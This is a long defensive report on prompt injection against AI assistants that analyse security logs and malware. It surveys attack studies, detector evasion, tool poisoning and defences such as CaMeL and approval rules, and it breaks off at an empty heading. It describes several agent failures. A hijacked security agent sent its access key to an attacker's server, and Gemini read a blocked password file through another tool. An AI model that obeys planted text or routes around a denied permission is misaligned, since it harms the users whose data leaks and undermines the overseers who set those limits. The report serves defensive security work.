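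The older results still matter to organisations that can't send confidential files to an outside company. They may have to run a small open model on their own machines, and Qwen3-8B is much more like those models than a frontier model is. Such text could succeed less often against a commercial product than in these tests because of the product's other checks, or more often if the product gives the model less evidence than the researchers did.

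### From one reading to many

A low success rate can add up when an assistant reads hostile material every day. If planted text succeeds with probability p at each reading, it fails in all of k independent readings with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a rate of 1%, this is about 10% over ten readings, 63% over 100 and more than 99.9% over 1,000.

A model that follows no planted commands in a test may still follow one in use. Claude Sonnet 4.6 issued the planted command in none of Shah's 160 trials, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends to 2.3%. At that rate, the chance of it issuing the command at least once in 100 independent readings would be about 90%.

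However, the formula overstates the risk when a model reads the same text repeatedly, because those readings are not independent. The model tends to react to the text in the same way each time. GPT-4o resisted one of Shah's planted texts in all five trials and obeyed another in all five. If a model always obeys half of the texts it meets and never obeys the other half, its average rate is 50%, and the formula gives a 97% chance of at least one success in five readings. But if it reads one text five times, the chance is still 50%, because all five readings have the same result.

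The same dependence makes the test results less certain than they appear. If all five trials of a text always ended the same way, Shah's 160 trials would amount to only 32 independent ones, and no successes in 32 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. Running a suspicious file through the same model again is also a poor check, because text that misled the model once will probably do so again.

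Attackers can raise the risk by learning from their failures. They can try several texts on a publicly available model and send only the one that works. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in an unrelated paper also called *ALIBI*, adapted false code comments to each detector's explanations and overturned more than 90% of the correct verdicts from four systems built on small or older models. Thornton's comments, which had no significant effect, were fixed in advance. Tests with fixed text can therefore greatly underestimate the success rate of an attacker who can revise it.

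The formula also assumes that the attacker needs only one success. That holds for tool hijacking, where a single command can open the firewall, but an intruder who wants to stay hidden may need the assistant to misread every log entry. Suppose an intrusion leaves five entries, the assistant labels each one separately, and planted text succeeds 68% of the time, as false authority did with gpt-4o-mini. If the readings were independent, the chance of all five entries passing as benign would be 0.68^5, or about 15%. If the model reacted to all five in the same way, the chance would be 68%. Dependence between readings therefore makes an intrusion easier to hide, even though it makes a hijack less likely over many readings.

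## How should instructions found in the material be handled?

Since no model resists planted text every time, a security team needs a rule for how its assistant handles such text. Fetterman recommends building analysis systems that always treat text inside a sample as evidence, never as an instruction. In the invented log from earlier, an assistant following this rule would report the line in the browser-name field rather than obey or skip it.

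The rule has to cover claims as well as orders, because false context misled models far more often than direct orders did. The same log line also contains the claim that the traffic is an approved test. The assistant should report this as the sender's claim and look for support in a source the sender can't write to, such as the company's own schedule of tests. If it finds none, it should treat the claim as a reason to suspect the sender.

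How suspicious an embedded instruction is depends on the material. In a code repository, a note telling AI tools how to run the tests is ordinary, but one telling them to skip a file is not. Talos's CAIRN toolkit searches for such text but doesn't treat it as proof. Help Net Security describes the toolkit's lowest tier as confirming only that a sample contains AI-related text.

An analyst can write the rule into the prompt, but the rule works only if the model follows it, and the planted text is meant to mislead the model. Engineers have therefore tried several ways to support the rule from outside the model.

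### Marking the target as data

The easiest measure is to mark off the untrusted text and tell the model how to treat it. *Spotlighting* does this with special delimiters. A related method, *prompt sandwiching*, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on that task.

Pandey and Bhujang tested marking in their log experiment. Their plain prompt ran the log's fields together. The next version put each field inside named tags and told the model that the values were untrusted data. Two further versions kept the tags and the warning, and each added one more measure. The table shows how often the most effective kinds of planted text succeeded.

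| Defence | False authority, labels | Imitated format, summaries | Imitated format, recommendations | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 68% | 96% | 39% | 26.6% |
| Tags and warning | 15% | 75% | 37% | 17.3% |
| Tags, warning and keyword filter | 22% | 27% | 8% | 13.2% |
| Tags, warning and fixed output | 33% | 38% | 10% | 11.8% |

Tags and a warning worked well against false claims of authority but did little against imitated formatting, which is unsurprising because an attacker can type similar tags, as Gaslight's author did. Programmers usually deal with this by escaping, or replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes, so that a forged closing tag no longer matches the real one. Pandey and Bhujang recommend escaping but didn't test it. Escaping reliably protects software that parses tags, but a language model has no such parser and may still treat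 an escaped tag as a boundary, just as some models accepted forged markers with the wrong kind of brackets.

The averages in the last column overstate the strength of all the defences, because they include orders disguised as encoded data, which never worked, and direct orders, which rarely did. An attacker who chose the most effective text for summaries would have succeeded 96% of the time against the plain prompt, 75% against tags, 35% against the keyword filter and 38% against fixed output.

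### Removing suspicious text

The keyword filter replaced likely injections with a placeholder before the model saw the log. This cut the success rate of imitated formatting in summaries from 75% to 27%. However, direct orders distorted 15% of summaries with the filter and 5% without it. This may be because the filter sometimes removed part of the attack along with the order, which left the model with a less alarming entry.

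Filters are particularly error-prone on security material, which is full of strange text even when nobody has planted instructions in it. Ali and colleagues tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a piece of text. It reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 45.8%, but accuracy on harmless security tasks fell from 91.5% to 75.0%. They attribute the loss of accuracy to the filter removing legitimate material that resembled an attack.

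A filter should work on a copy and record where it removed something and how much. Otherwise, it may delete the best evidence in the case without anyone noticing.

### Letting ordinary software read first

Conventional software can often extract what the analyst needs before any material reaches a model. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces a description of spyware that begins with a long JavaScript comment containing fake system instructions and text meant to trigger a model's safety rules. A parser that passes on only the working code would remove this comment, along with FRUITSHELL's. The attacker can't easily prevent this, because the parser can safely leave out any text the program never uses.

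Parsing helps less when the planted text is part of the program's data. In the experiments on Ghidra agents, the text was a string in the program, so Ghidra passed it on with the rest of the decompiled code. Software could replace each long string with a note of its length and location, so the analyst could look up the original. But strings also contain server addresses, file names and ransom notes, and an assistant that never sees them will understand the program less well.

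Logs suit this approach better, because much of what matters in them can be counted. In the invented break-in, a simple program could report several hundred failed logins from one address, followed by a successful one. An assistant could recognise the attack from those facts without reading the browser name. Other attacks are visible only in text that the attacker wrote, such as SQL injection in a requested URL. A conventional detection rule can flag these and pass only the rule's name to the model, but the model would then miss any of these that no rule covers.

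Pandey and Bhujang say the simplest mitigation is to separate attacker-controlled text from instructions. They tested only a partial form of this, using tags, so their results don't show how much safer the model would have been without receiving the free text at all.

### Restricting the output

Software can also limit what the assistant can return. Pandey and Bhujang allowed only three labels (benign, suspicious or malicious) and three prewritten recommendations. This kind of restriction, called a schema, stops planted text from adding anything unexpected to the result. For example, it would have kept out the phishing link that Tenable's researchers got into Gemini Cloud Assist's summary.

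Checks on a model's output can work very well when the target is known in advance. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its text over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was a check in the application's own code before each reply reached the user, which let through no secrets in 15,000 attacks. But a program can't search for a false verdict the way it can search for a known secret, because "benign" is a permitted answer whether or not it is true.

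In the log experiment, fixed output seems to have made labels less reliable. Attacks claiming false authority succeeded 15% of the time with tags and a warning, and 33% when the output was also fixed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that once the model had accepted the false claim, the restricted choice led it to choose benign more often, but nobody has tested that explanation. They also didn't try the keyword filter and fixed output together, so it isn't clear whether the combination would do better than either alone.

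A more useful schema would require evidence for each verdict. Pandey and Bhujang recommend making the model cite the fields that support any benign verdict. Software could then check that each cited field exists, that the quotation is accurate and that an outsider couldn't have written the value. A benign verdict that relied on the browser name would fail the last check.

### Detecting planted text

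A detector scans the target for signs of injection before the assistant reads it. Crawford and McClure compared two detectors for their Ghidra agent. One searched for text in angle brackets, because their planted text imitated the markers that separate chat messages. The other was a trained classifier in which a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, converted each text into a list of numbers, and a neural network used them to estimate how likely the text was to be malicious.

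The pattern search found 60% of the malicious texts in the test set and raised no false alarms. The classifier found all of them, and five out of six of its alarms were correct. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 41 texts, only five of them malicious. Finding five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 48%, so the perfect score alone is weak evidence that the classifier is reliable.

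Crawford and McClure also tried both detectors on the 20 programs that had misled the agent. Swapping the angle brackets for square ones defeated the pattern search in all 20. The classifier still caught every program when it read the list of text strings that Ghidra extracts from a file, but it flagged only 15 of 24 functions in the decompiled code. The classifier averages its numbers over the whole text, so the surrounding code may have diluted the signal.

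They then used their attack software to tune the planted text against the classifier and the agent's model together. In 13 of 20 programs, the software found text that misled the model and that the classifier classed as harmless in the decompiled code. (For the string list, they report success in all 20 programs in one passage but two failures in another.) They could also store the text so that it appeared in the decompiled code but not in the string list, and this version misled the model in 18 of 20 programs.

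These results largely support Fetterman's claim that planted text must be plaintext, but not the conclusion that it is therefore always detectable. All the text that misled the agent was readable in the material the agent received, even when it was missing from the string list. The 13 evasions show that readable text isn't always recognisable as planted. A false product description is even harder to recognise, because genuine programs contain product descriptions too.

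A detector can also miss readable text if it scans the wrong place. CAIRN relies on strings extracted by other services, so it could miss text stored the way Crawford and McClure describe. A security team should therefore run its detector on the exact text that will enter the model's context. Fetterman's claim is more accurate for crude attacks such as the copied FRUITSHELL comment.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

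Training models to rank messages by role helps, but it is far from a complete defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that existing attacks on GPT-4o-mini with such a ranking scored 0.68 and 0.75 out of 1 on two benchmarks, before anyone had adapted them to the defence.

Ali and colleagues found a larger benefit. Ranking instructions reduced the average attack success rate from 80.4% to 36.0%, and general safety training reduced it to 40.4%. Their system, SecureCAI, reduced it to 4.3% (4.2% for logs and 5.1% for malware).

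SecureCAI starts from five written principles for security work. These include keeping the analyst's instructions separate from the material and not letting the material change how serious a threat appears. Ali and colleagues then train the model on pairs of replies, one that follows the principles and one that breaks them, to make replies that follow them more likely. They also train it away from known unsafe replies and filter its input. The principles contributed the most. Without them, the attack success rate rose to 18.9%, compared with 12.4% without the training on pairs and 9.2% without the filter.

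SecureCAI also scored 95.1% on harmless tasks, compared with 91.5% for the untrained model, so the protection didn't appear to make it less useful. But the 4.3% attack success rate may be too low, because some of the test examples may also have been in the training data. Four kinds of attack that Ali and colleagues left out of training are a better test, and these succeeded 7.9% of the time. At that rate, planted text would still mislead the assistant in about one poisoned file in 13.

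### When attackers adapt to the defence

Most of these tests used attacks that the researchers had fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when the attacker studies the defence first. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. A program generated attacks, scored the results and revised the best attempts. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition.

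Reported attack success rates were originally near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks raised them above 90% for most. For spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, the rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95%. For a model trained to resist injection, it rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71%. On a subset of the tests, the attack program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants between them succeeded in all of them.

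Later work supports this. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates on a fixed test failed up to 50% of the time once attackers adapted. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing defences, found that defences effective on one benchmark often failed on others.

A malware author usually has less feedback and computing power than these attackers did. Nasr and colleagues' program received the result of each attempt, including the detectors' confidence scores, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. Someone who plants text in a file usually has to practise on a public model instead, but keeping the defence secret may not stop them. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call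 both times, MELON flags the call as caused by planted text. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of this method and 95% with full knowledge.

The results also mainly concern jailbreaks and agents that took unwanted actions, so they don't directly show how often an adaptive attacker could change a malware verdict. But they do show that a near-zero score on fixed attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop a determined opponent. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which make up much of what researchers have found in malware so far.

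### How recent models score

Some developers now test their own models against attackers who adapt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, that result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.8%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

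Cheaper models are catching up at resisting hidden instructions, which matters to teams that process large numbers of files. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan test, mostly when it operated a graphical interface.

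Graphical interfaces were also a weak point for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts against it in a restricted coding environment failed. In a graphical interface, attackers got through 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with added safeguards. An assistant that reads text and code is therefore probably safer than one that examines malware by operating a test machine through its screen.

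TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. A poisoned log usually reaches an assistant the second way. VentureBeat reports that Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection but didn't publish a figure.

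Scores from different companies are hard to compare. In VentureBeat's example, OpenAI's 0.963 is the share of known attacks that a model resisted in one setting, while Anthropic's 31.5% is the success rate of an attacker who adapted across 129 browser environments. The scores also mostly measure whether an agent does something the attacker wants, so a security team that relies on an assistant's verdicts needs its own test, with claims planted in the kinds of logs or files the team handles.

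### What a detector's alarm means when planted text is rare

A detector for planted instructions may still be worth running against copied comments and other crude attempts, even if determined attackers can evade it. The amount of work it creates depends mainly on how rare planted instructions are.

Suppose a security team checks 10,000 files and 0.5% of them, or 50, contain planted text. The detector catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 9,950 files. On average, it will flag 47.5 files correctly and 99.5 by mistake. The chance that a flagged file really contains planted text is

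47.5 / (47.5 + 99.5) ≈ 32%.

About two in three alarms are therefore false, even though the detector classifies about 99% of all files correctly. Automatically rejecting every flagged file would discard about 100 harmless ones, while spending five minutes on each of the 147 alarms would take an analyst about 12 hours.

A slightly worse detector creates much more work. Crawford and McClure's classifier appears to have raised a false alarm on one of 36 harmless texts (2.8%). At that rate, the team would get about 276 false alarms, and only 15% of all alarms would be correct.

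The absence of an alarm shouldn't count as evidence that a file is harmless. The estimate that only about one in 3,900 unflagged files contains planted text assumes that the detector catches 95% of the text attackers actually use. If attackers tuned their text until the detector caught only 35%, as it did in the test on decompiled code, more than 32 of the 50 files with planted text would pass unnoticed.

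### What to do with a find

When an assistant or detector finds instruction-like text that doesn't belong in the material, the team can handle it in four steps.

1. Preserve the original. Before any filter changes the material, software should save an exact copy and its cryptographic hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. It should also record where the text was, such as the log entry and field.

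2. Quote the text in marked form. Software should copy the quotation from the saved original, because a model might shorten it or make it sound less serious. The report should label it as text from the target, give its location and escape any formatting, so that a link isn't clickable and a forged tag appears as plain characters.

3. Flag it to a person, whatever the verdict. A benign verdict on a file that asks for one deserves particular attention. The analyst can run the assistant again on a copy without the planted text, and a different verdict would suggest that the text had influenced the first one. The rest of the material still needs a full analysis, since the text may be there to distract from it.

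4. Keep the raw text out of later prompts. A case report often goes to other AI tools, for example to summarise open cases or draft a message to a customer, and a quotation that is safe for a person to read can mislead the next model. Those tools should receive a reference number and a neutral description written by ordinary software, such as "entry 412 contains text addressed to an AI system". An assistant's own paraphrase is less safe, because it may repeat the attacker's claim that the traffic was an approved test as if it were a finding.

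## Which tools should the assistant have?

The security agent that Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning hijacked in August 2025 had a tool that could run any Linux command. The agent only needed to fetch web pages from the test server, but the tool could also run the planted command that would have given an attacker control of the tester's machine.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 versions of the attack ten times each. Without defences, 128 of the 140 attempts (91%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 70% for text disguised as comments to 100% for the most direct versions. In one version, the agent sent its own settings, including an access key, to the server.

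With four layers of defence switched on, none of the 140 attempts succeeded. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning still call their own protection fragile, because any new model capability could create a way to bypass it. Three of the layers look for signs of an attack in the pages the agent fetches, the scripts it writes and the commands it is about to run. The fourth runs the agent's commands in a container, a disposable environment separated from the rest of the machine. The container limits what a hijacked agent can reach, even if the other layers miss the attack. The published results are for all four layers together, so they don't show how much the container contributed.

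*Least privilege*, an old principle of computer security, limits damage in the same way by giving each program only the access its task requires. If an assistant's only tool reads lines from one log, the worst a hijacker can do with that tool is read other lines of the same log. This limit holds however convincing the planted text is, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

Taking a tool away from a model protects much better than telling the model not to use it. In Shah's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B issued some planted commands even when the prompt asked it only to report. Without a tool for running commands, it could only have written them in its report.

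A tool can also do more than its name suggests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that many users of its coding agent have pre-approved every command that starts the Python interpreter. Python can delete files, contact servers and start other programs, so this is practically the same as approving every command. A tool that returns one function from a decompiled program is therefore much safer for a security team than a general command line that could retrieve the same function.

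### Two rules for combining tools

Tools that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that an assistant shouldn't have at the same time: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. If an assistant has all three, an attacker can use text it reads to make it collect private data and send it to them. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", thinks the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three. He distrusts products advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

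Outside communication includes more than sending messages. An assistant can also leak data by displaying an image from an outside server or offering the user a link, because the address of the image or link can contain the data. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such an email loaded outside images, which could pass download links for the user's files to an attacker.

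Even a carefully restricted tool can leak private information. Claude's web-fetching tool was meant to visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but it also followed links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used this to build a site where Claude revealed the user's name through the links it chose. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

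Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to harmful actions as well as theft. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three, the agent needs human supervision or some other reliable check.

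An analysis assistant nearly always has property A, because an attacker may have written part of the material it analyses. Under the rule, the security team therefore has to choose between B and C. The table applies the rule to four common tasks.

| Task | A: untrusted input | B: private data or sensitive systems | C: changes or outside contact | Suitable tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a log | Yes | Yes, since logs identify users and machines | No | Read this log and return plain text |
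| Decompiling a binary | Yes | Usually not, unless the program is confidential | No | List and read this file's functions and strings |
| Running a sample | Yes | No, if the test machine contains only invented data | Yes | Start, observe and reset one disposable machine |
| Filing a ticket | Yes, if the assistant has read the target | Yes, the case system | Yes | Draft the ticket for a person to approve |

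The log summary satisfies both rules only if the software displays it as plain text. If the software loads images or makes links clickable, as in Tenable's test of Gemini Cloud Assist, the assistant has a way to communicate with the outside.

The two rules treat filing a ticket differently. A ticket that stays inside the company sends nothing to an attacker, so the trifecta is incomplete. But the task has all three of Meta's properties, and a false ticket could close an investigation or send a colleague to the wrong machine.

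Running a sample satisfies the Rule of Two but can still cause harm. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison at first welcomed the rule because it covers changes as well as data theft. He later added that Meta was wrong to mark the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. A hijacked assistant with no private data could still use the test machine to attack someone else, which is one reason to limit its network access. Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and that it doesn't prevent misinformation in the agent's answer.

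Meta's rule applies to a session, so an agent can sometimes exchange one property for another. For example, it can do research on the internet and then permanently disconnect before it opens internal systems. An assistant that has read a hostile log can't safely be given a tool for acting afterwards, even if it reads no more logs, because the planted text is still in its context. The action has to happen in a new session, and someone has to decide what information may pass to it from the old one.

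### Separating reading from acting

Engineers have developed several designs for acting on hostile material without letting it choose the action. In the *dual-model pattern*, a privileged model has the tools but never sees the material, while a quarantined model reads the material but has no tools. Ordinary software passes requests between them. If an analyst asks for a ticket about last night's log, the work goes as follows:

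1. The privileged model reads the analyst's request and asks the software to fetch the log. The software stores the log and returns only a label, such as LOG1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of LOG1. The software gives the log and this question to the quarantined model.
3. The quarantined model writes a summary. The software stores it as SUMMARY1 and again returns only the label.
4. The privileged model asks the ticket tool to create a ticket containing SUMMARY1. The software inserts the text, which the privileged model never sees.

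A planted order to change the firewall would reach only the quarantined model, which has no firewall tool. But the attacker may still influence an action the analyst requested. Suppose the analyst asks the system to block the intruder's address. The privileged model gets the address from the quarantined model and passes it, as ADDRESS1, to the firewall tool. If planted text leads the quarantined model to return the address of the company's own mail server, the system will block the company's email.

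*Plan-then-execute* needs only one model. The model writes a list of tool calls before it sees any untrusted text, and the harness refuses any call that isn't on the list. If the plan is to read the log and draft a ticket, nothing in the log can add a firewall call. But text planted in the log can still change what the ticket says, because the model reads the log before writing the ticket.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, combines a fixed plan with two models and records where each piece of data came from. A privileged model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted data. A special interpreter then runs the program step by step. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts it in a required form, such as a date or an address. Willison called CaMeL a promising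 new direction after more than two years of very little progress.

The interpreter records the source of each value and who may receive it. Before every tool call, it checks these records against policies that engineers have written. In the firewall example, a policy could require a person's approval for any address taken from a log. An analyst would then see the mail server's address before it reached the firewall, a protection that the basic dual-model pattern lacks.

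AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday office tasks while reading planted text that contains instructions for other tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the benchmark's tasks with what the paper calls provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The defence therefore reduced the number of tasks completed by about one in 12. "Provable" here means that the interpreter enforces the policies whatever instructions the text contains, but an attack that no policy covers can still succeed.

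These designs would probably limit an assistant more in malware analysis than in office work. A model can often list the steps of an office task in advance, but a reverse engineer chooses which function to read next after seeing the last one. A program written in advance can include some choices, such as examining every function that contacts the internet. It can't include a question that only occurs to the analyst halfway through, and the privileged model can't supply that question because it never sees the code. These designs are therefore better suited to routinely sorting logs than to studying an unfamiliar program.

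None of these designs can guarantee a correct verdict. If a log falsely describes an attack as an approved test, the quarantined model may return "benign". CaMeL can record that this verdict came from the log, and a policy can prevent the system from closing a case based on it, but the verdict is still wrong. Pandey and Bhujang's model also had no tools, and planted text still distorted its labels and summaries.

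Simpler restrictions also don't guarantee accurate findings. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which Willison welcomed in June 2026, limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make, so planted text has fewer ways to send out private data. According to OpenAI's help page, an injection in an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. A security team therefore needs a separate check on the findings, whichever tool design it chooses.

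### Tool servers that write part of the context

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes it easy to connect a model to tools from many developers. A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and a client inside the harness connects to it. At the start of a session, the client fetches each server's list of tools and puts the tools' names, descriptions and parameters into the model's context. The servers' developers have therefore written part of the context before the analyst opens the target.

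In *tool poisoning*, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, a guide from the security company Elastic, show that the attack can work without the model calling the poisoned tool. In one of their examples, the description of a tool that returns inspirational quotes contains instructions to alter payments made through a different tool. Clients often hide descriptions from the user, who may see only a harmless name.

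A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. Another server may offer a tool with the same name as a trusted one and describe it as the safer choice. A tool's parameters can also cause leaks. Beretta and colleagues created a code-formatting tool with a parameter that requested the conversation history as "context", and GitHub Copilot sent the tool part of Copilot's system prompt and a list of its other tools.

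Servers can also have ordinary software flaws. Beretta and colleagues cite researchers who examined public MCP servers in March 2025 and found that 43% of those they tested would let an attacker run commands. A server on the analyst's machine may have access to everything the analyst can open.

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) compared seven clients, most of them coding tools. They set up malicious tools on a local server in November 2025, gave each client a harmless request and recorded what happened. "Partial" in the table means that the attack met some warning or limit.

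| Client | Read sensitive files | Log the user's activity | Create a misleading link | Run a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
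| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

No client was safe against all four attacks. Huang and colleagues name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure, although Cline ran the remote script when they explicitly asked it to. Much of the protection came from the models, so the table doesn't reliably rank the clients. Four clients used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Cursor used its default selection of models. With a different model, Cursor might have done better and Continue might have done worse.

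The versions are also about a year old, so the individual results may no longer hold. The lack of checks in the clients is more informative. Five of the seven did not inspect tool descriptions before accepting them, and the other two did so only partially. A team that relies on the model's refusals could lose that protection when it switches to a cheaper model, even if it keeps the same client.

A security team can reduce these risks by connecting only the servers a task requires and starting a separate session for the next task. It can also save a copy of every approved description and have software disconnect any server whose descriptions change. For frequent tasks, a small server that the team writes itself is easier to check than a public one with dozens of functions.

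Deciding which tools are dangerous is harder to automate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model that sorts tools by consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. Its labels exactly matched those of human reviewers for 69 of 100 unfamiliar tools, many chosen for their difficulty. The model was given only each tool's name, description and parameters, which a malicious author could falsify.

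### Which actions need a person's approval?

An assistant that has read hostile material shouldn't open a firewall or close a case on its own. An analyst should first approve any action that is hard to undo, reaches outside the analysis environment or changes how the team responds to an attack. Examples include deleting evidence, writing to a customer and uploading a confidential file to a public scanner. Reading another function in the same program meets none of these conditions, so it needs no approval.

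OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. An analyst who is allowed to change the firewall has not necessarily approved a particular change that an assistant makes using their credentials.

Approval only helps if people consider the request, and there is good evidence that they often don't. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do object when they stop to read.

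Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company compared the testers with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers refused. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have blocked only six more, for a total of 943 (89.6%).

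Anthropic has an interest in this result because it sells the product. The testers worked in an environment created for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than an analyst on a real case. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. However, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate was lower after many requests.

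In Yan's experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved each action separately, some had a model review the actions, and some set rules in advance for each kind of consequence. Participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, compared with about 54% for the model and 40% under the rules.

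The rules did badly because participants rarely used them to decide in advance what the assistant could do. For 114 of the 140 rules, they chose to be asked each time. They then approved most of these requests, and their approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

Yan's participants may have done better than Anthropic's testers because they saw only 18 actions, described in everyday terms, and had just practised judging similar ones. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but both give a security team reason to keep approval requests few and easy to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 paper on agents and filesystems, links user review to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of the reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. Many requests show a command but not its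 effect, and approving a command that starts a script also approves everything in the script.

A request for approval should state what will change, on which machine, and whether the analyst can undo it. Ordinary software should write this description from the tool call. If the assistant writes it, text planted in the material being analysed may influence the description as well as cause the harmful action.

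*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies them permission. In an attack that Willison describes, the file tools in Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked access to a file containing passwords, so Gemini read it with the command tool instead. If an analyst refuses an action because its purpose is wrong, the harness should stop the task rather than let the assistant try again with a different tool.

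### Can a model approve actions instead?

Automatic review isn't affected by fatigue, and in one outside test it appeared to stop every injection against three Claude models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each against the models in auto mode, and reports that none of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. Injections succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts with OpenAI's automatic review and in 19.03% without it.

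The test provides little evidence of how much auto mode itself contributed, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. With no review, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time, which would be about two of 2,160 attempts across three models. The attacks were also tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. In a different test, Apollo Research inserted harmful actions into coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier at first missed 12% of them, and still missed 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo designed these cases to find weaknesses, so the classifier would probably miss a smaller share in ordinary use.

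Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. He also doubts that any reviewer of this kind could stop a malicious package whose setup instructions call for a second, innocent-looking package that steals data, because every command would look like normal preparation for running the tests. Analysts who open untrusted repositories are especially likely to encounter such instructions.

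Automatic review may also depend on how the analyst supplies the target to the assistant. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much access different defences leave open, found that auto mode allowed every tool call it reviewed when the user's message contained the instruction for that call. This is reasonable when the user wrote the instruction, but an analyst who pastes a log into the chat puts the attacker's words in the user's message too. Nobody appears to have tested whether auto mode would treat those words as the analyst's instructions. Until someone does, it is safer to supply the log as a file that the assistant opens with a tool.

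### The case for fewer restrictions

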